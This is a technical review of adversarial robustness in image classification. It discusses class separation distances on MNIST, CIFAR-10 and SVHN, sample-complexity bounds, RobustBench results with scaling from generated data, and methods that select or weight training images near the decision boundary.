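Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far each image is from the nearest training image of another class. They used the ℓ_∞ distance, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distances they found were:

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Between training images | From test to training images |
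|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For a robust classifier to exist, the attack radius has to be at most half the smallest distance between images of different classes. In the training sets, half that distance is 3.7 times the usual attack radius for MNIST, 3.4 times for CIFAR-10, 1.5 times for SVHN and 18 times for Restricted ImageNet.

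The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with different labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also contains three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

If the classes really are this far apart, a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest class is robust to perturbations of up to half that distance. But building it requires knowing every possible image of each class, not just a sample.

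### What the distances leave open

The smallest distance in a sample cannot be smaller than the smallest distance in the distribution, and adding images can lower it but never raise it. The table is consistent with this for CIFAR-10, where the minimum distance between images from different classes is smaller over the about 1.1 billion pairs within the training set than over the about 450 million pairs of a test image and a training image.

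Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the true classes may come closer together than the samples do, but argue that such images must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is closer than 0.22 to a training image with another label. From this we can estimate, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 3 in 10,000 new images would be that close.

Separation in the ℓ_∞ norm is also a weak condition. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and two images are at least 0.212 apart if any one of these numbers differs by that much. Two different photographs are nearly always this far apart, whatever they show. Apart from near-duplicates, the images would probably be almost as well separated if their labels were random.

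Classes can be far apart without any hyperplane separating them, as with the concentric circles of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell. The lower bound of order d/n on the parallel segments assumes that some hyperplane is robust up to radius r but no further. The image measurements show a large gap between the classes, but they don't show that a robust hyperplane exists.

Without a hyperplane, separation guarantees very little. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved that if some classifier is robust at ℓ_∞ radius s on data in the unit cube, the nearest-neighbor rule has an average robust loss of at most 1 percent at radius s/2 after

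37 ⌈1/s⌉^d

examples, where ⌈1/s⌉ is 1/s rounded up. For CIFAR-10 with s = 0.106 and d = 3,072, this number has more than 3,000 digits.

Prach and Lampert also constructed separated data that do require exponentially many examples. The first d − 1 coordinates of each input are random signs, +1 or −1, and the label y is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate is ty, where t is very small. An ordinary learner can get the label from the last coordinate, but an adversary can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the label of every combination of signs. When d = 27, a million examples cover at most 1.5 percent of the 67 million combinations. The learner must guess the labels of the rest, so its robust loss averages at least 49 percent.

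A robust classifier exists for every radius below 1, and the adversary needs only a radius of t. The difficulty therefore does not depend on an exact margin, whereas on the segments it did. As on the grid of Li and colleagues, all the data lie close to a hyperplane, but each example gives information only about its own label.

### Training on smaller subsets

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN of different sizes to test whether real images require more data for robustness than for accuracy. For each subset size and attack radius, they recorded the best test accuracy among networks of different sizes, trained against attacks of different strengths. Reaching any given accuracy took considerably more images under attack than without one. On SVHN, which had enough images for the curves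 to level off, standard accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy (100 percent minus the robust loss).

On CIFAR-10, their network was large enough to fit the training set almost perfectly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 87 percent without an attack but only 47 percent under attack, which was the best published robust accuracy at the time. Yang and colleagues found similar gaps between training and test robustness with newer training methods, and narrowed them with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

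Thresholding, which had helped on MNIST, made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as the binary model would suggest.

Prach and Lampert repeated the experiment with a more reliable measure of robustness. An attack may miss a successful perturbation, so robust accuracy measured by attacks can be too high. They used networks whose output vector never changes by more than the input does in Euclidean distance. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than √2 times the attack radius, no attack within that radius can succeed. The certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition, so it is never higher than the true robust accuracy.

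They also trained longer on smaller subsets, so every run used the same amount of computation. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy. More computation on the same images helped much less. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the curve of accuracy against sample size was almost flat for very small samples, and on MNIST it leveled off near the top.

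This is much slower than the rates for separated linear data. If the robust loss were proportional to d/n, each doubling of the sample would halve it. One of Prach and Lampert's networks had a certified robust accuracy of 61.7 percent on CIFAR-10. At 5 points per doubling, it would need about 50 times as many images (nearly six doublings) to reach 90 percent, and probably more because the curve flattens.

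### Directions too small for a robust classifier

CIFAR-10 has something in common with the example in which a tiny last coordinate gives away the label. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. They then trained networks on images rebuilt from only some of these directions:

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Standard test accuracy |
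|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

An ordinary classifier can learn most of what it needs from directions in which the images barely vary, but even a small attack can cancel the differences between images along these directions. Differences along the first 16 principal components are large enough to withstand attacks. A network could use these components to fit the training images robustly, but they are little help in predicting the labels of new images.

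When Prach and Lampert combined the first 16 components with those after the 512th, leaving out the middle ones, standard accuracy was 86 percent and robust accuracy only 35 percent. This supports the view that robust learning on images is harder because it has to use different features. It does not show that CIFAR-10 needs exponentially many images, since the middle components contain information that a robust classifier can use.

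### Extra real and generated images

The largest gains have come from adding images. The public leaderboard RobustBench compares classifiers under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some with access to the network's internals and some without. *RobustBench*, the paper about the leaderboard, cites a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original robustness evaluations. For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ_∞ radius is 8/255, about 0.031.

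At this radius, the 2019 network of Carmon and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 59.53 percent on RobustBench. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, report 49.2 percent for a network of the same architecture trained without extra images, and about 65 percent for a larger network that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2021. The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench under the strongest known attack was still 73.71 percent as of April 2026, achieved by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

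| Training data besides CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.2% |
| 500,000 real images without labels (Carmon and colleagues) | 59.5% |
| 100 million generated images (Gowal and colleagues) | about 65% |
| 300 million generated images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.7% |

From the second row to the last, the number of extra images grows by a factor of 600, or about nine doublings. Robust accuracy rises by 14 points, or about 1.5 points per doubling, even though the networks also became larger and the image generators better. The best network has a standard accuracy of 93.68 percent.

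The leading RobustBench entry for CIFAR-100 in April 2026, which used 50 million generated images, had a standard accuracy of 75.22 percent and a robust accuracy of only 42.66 percent.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much further this approach can go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, using each image only once apart from a few exceptions. They then fitted the test loss to the formula

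A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. A, α and β are constants, while B and E also depend on image quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Even for perfect generated images in unlimited numbers, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent. Reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their best network.

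Additional data is less useful when the images are of lower quality. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also stresses this in its review of earlier work.

Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark. In a small study with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10 percent of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. The benchmark counts a classifier as wrong if it gives such an image a better-fitting label.

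This also limits what we can conclude from the distances between classes. The attacked images differ from test images by at most 0.031 in any pixel value, while images of different classes in the sample are at least 0.212 apart. If human judgment defines the classes, the classes are much closer together than they are in the sample, and no classifier can both match human judgment throughout every ball of radius 0.031 and have zero robust loss.

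### Selecting images near the decision boundary

If points near the margin are especially informative, a smaller set of well-chosen images should be nearly as useful as a large random one. Ghosh and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Their most successful method selects extra images in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images and use it to label the extra ones.
2. Describe each extra image by the output of the classifier's next-to-last layer, and group these descriptions into clusters.
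3. Choose images that are almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centers, since these are likely to lie near the decision boundary.
4. Add randomly chosen images, and train a new network on attacked versions of all the selected and labeled images.

For SVHN they had about 531,000 extra images of house numbers, and for CIFAR-10 about 500,000 from a larger collection of small photographs. The attack radius was 0.015 for SVHN and 0.031 for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

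| Extra images | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 49.2% |
| Random 20% | 73.2% | 54.2% |
| Selected 20% | 75.1% | 57.8% |
| All | 75.3% | 58.6% |

On CIFAR-10, a random fifth of the extra images gave about half the improvement from using all of them, and the selected fifth gave about nine tenths. On SVHN, replacing the classifier's own labels with true ones made almost no difference, so the gain came from the choice of images. This agrees with the single segment, where the learner needed positions much more than labels.

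The results depend on how points near the boundary are found. When Ghosh and colleagues selected the images the first classifier was least confident about, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.5 percent, barely higher than with random selection. They suspect that low-confidence images are often noisy outliers.

The size of the gain also depends on the attack used to measure it. Under projected gradient descent, which changes the image in many small steps to increase the classifier's loss, selection beats random choice on SVHN by 4.3 points with a fifth of the extra images. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, the advantage is only 1.9 points. On CIFAR-10, the advantage is 3.2 points under projected gradient descent and 3.6 under AutoAttack.

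Selection saves less training time than it appears to in the main comparison. There, the network was trained for up to 200 epochs with all 500,000 extra CIFAR-10 images, but for only 100 with the selected images. (An epoch here means 50,000 images, whatever the size of the dataset.) After 100 epochs, training with all the images gave 57.6 percent, nearly the same as the 57.8 percent with the selected ones. The difference was larger for generated images, with 55.9 percent for all of them and 57.2 percent for the selected ones.

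One can adjust the image generator to produce images near the boundary, instead of generating a million images and discarding most of them. With 200,000 such images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.4 percent, compared with 58.4 percent for a million ordinary generated images. The total computing time fell from 61 to 15.7 hours. Adjusting the generator for too long made the images worse and reduced robustness.

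Ghosh and colleagues also tried their selection method on chest X-rays. With a tenth of the extra images, their method gave a robust accuracy of 56 percent and random selection gave 53 percent. The labeled dataset has only 852 images, a fifth of them for testing, so the difference is about five test images.

The best results came from mixing images near the boundary with other images, with boundary images making up 40 percent of the selection for CIFAR-10 and 60 percent for SVHN. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the weaker results from using only boundary images to overfitting, since a training set of mostly boundary images no longer resembles the test data.

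### Weighting images near the boundary

Other methods keep all the training images but treat those near the boundary differently. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing approaches. GAIRAT and MAIL give boundary images more weight or emphasis, while MMA, HAT and TE reduce their weight or use weaker attacks on them.

Giving extra weight to points near the boundary has not brought a clear advantage under AutoAttack. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a network trained with GAIRAT, which weights points this way, has a robust accuracy of 59.64 percent. Carmon and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture and was also trained with extra data, has 59.53 percent.

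A small gain in accuracy can disappear when the attack takes the defense into account. MeanSparse, a different kind of method, is a filter that raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. According to RobustBench, an attack adapted to the filter reduced this to 73.10 percent, which is lower than the network's accuracy without the filter.

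Wang and colleagues examined how much boundary images contribute to adversarial training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with attacks of radius 8/255, and called an image a boundary image if the network labeled it correctly but an attack of radius 0.8/255 could change the label. In further runs, they reduced the attack radius for these images to 0.8/255 or zero. This changed the network's standard accuracy but hardly affected its robustness. When they reduced the attack radius for the other images instead, robustness fell considerably.

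This is evidence against concentrating the attacks in adversarial training on boundary images, but it does not show that the images are unimportant, because Wang and colleagues kept them in the training set and changed only the attacks. The maximum-margin classifier on a single segment uses the examples next to the gap without attacking them. The boundary images are also probably a small minority, so changing how the network trains on them would have a smaller effect even if every image contributed equally.

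### The model's boundary and the edge of a class

All these methods look for images near the boundary of a trained network. The lower bound for the segments concerns points at the edge of a class next to the gap, and these points are the same for every classifier. For a maximum-margin classifier on a segment, both criteria select the same examples, because the training points closest to its threshold are also closest to the gap.

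Images near a neural network's boundary need not be near another class. The boundary images of Wang and colleagues are within about 0.003 of the network's boundary. But every CIFAR-10 training image is at least 0.212 from the nearest training image of another class, so a boundary halfway between the classes would be at least 0.106 from every training image, more than 30 times as far. The boundary images are close to the network's boundary because that boundary is in the wrong place, and they may lie anywhere in their class.

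The selection method of Ghosh and colleagues also does not closely match the theorem. It measures distances in the next-to-last layer of a network trained without attacks, and this layer can place an image between two clusters even if its pixels are not unusually close to those of any image from another class. Choosing such images may still help, because the new network then trains on examples that are hard to classify.

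A more direct test would be to rank images by their distance, in the adversary's norm, to the nearest image of another class, then train one classifier on the closest images and another on the same number of random images, and compare their robust losses. Neither the selection experiments nor the experiment of Wang and colleagues does this.

Such a test would have to deal with bad labels and noise. In SVHN, the smallest distances came from a duplicated image with two different labels and from a very noisy image, so a learner that took the closest images would select these flawed examples first. It is also unclear whether image classes have an interior from which a learner could safely discard examples. On the two parallel flat pieces that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied, every data point borders the gap between the classes, so selecting points near the boundary would keep the whole training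 set.
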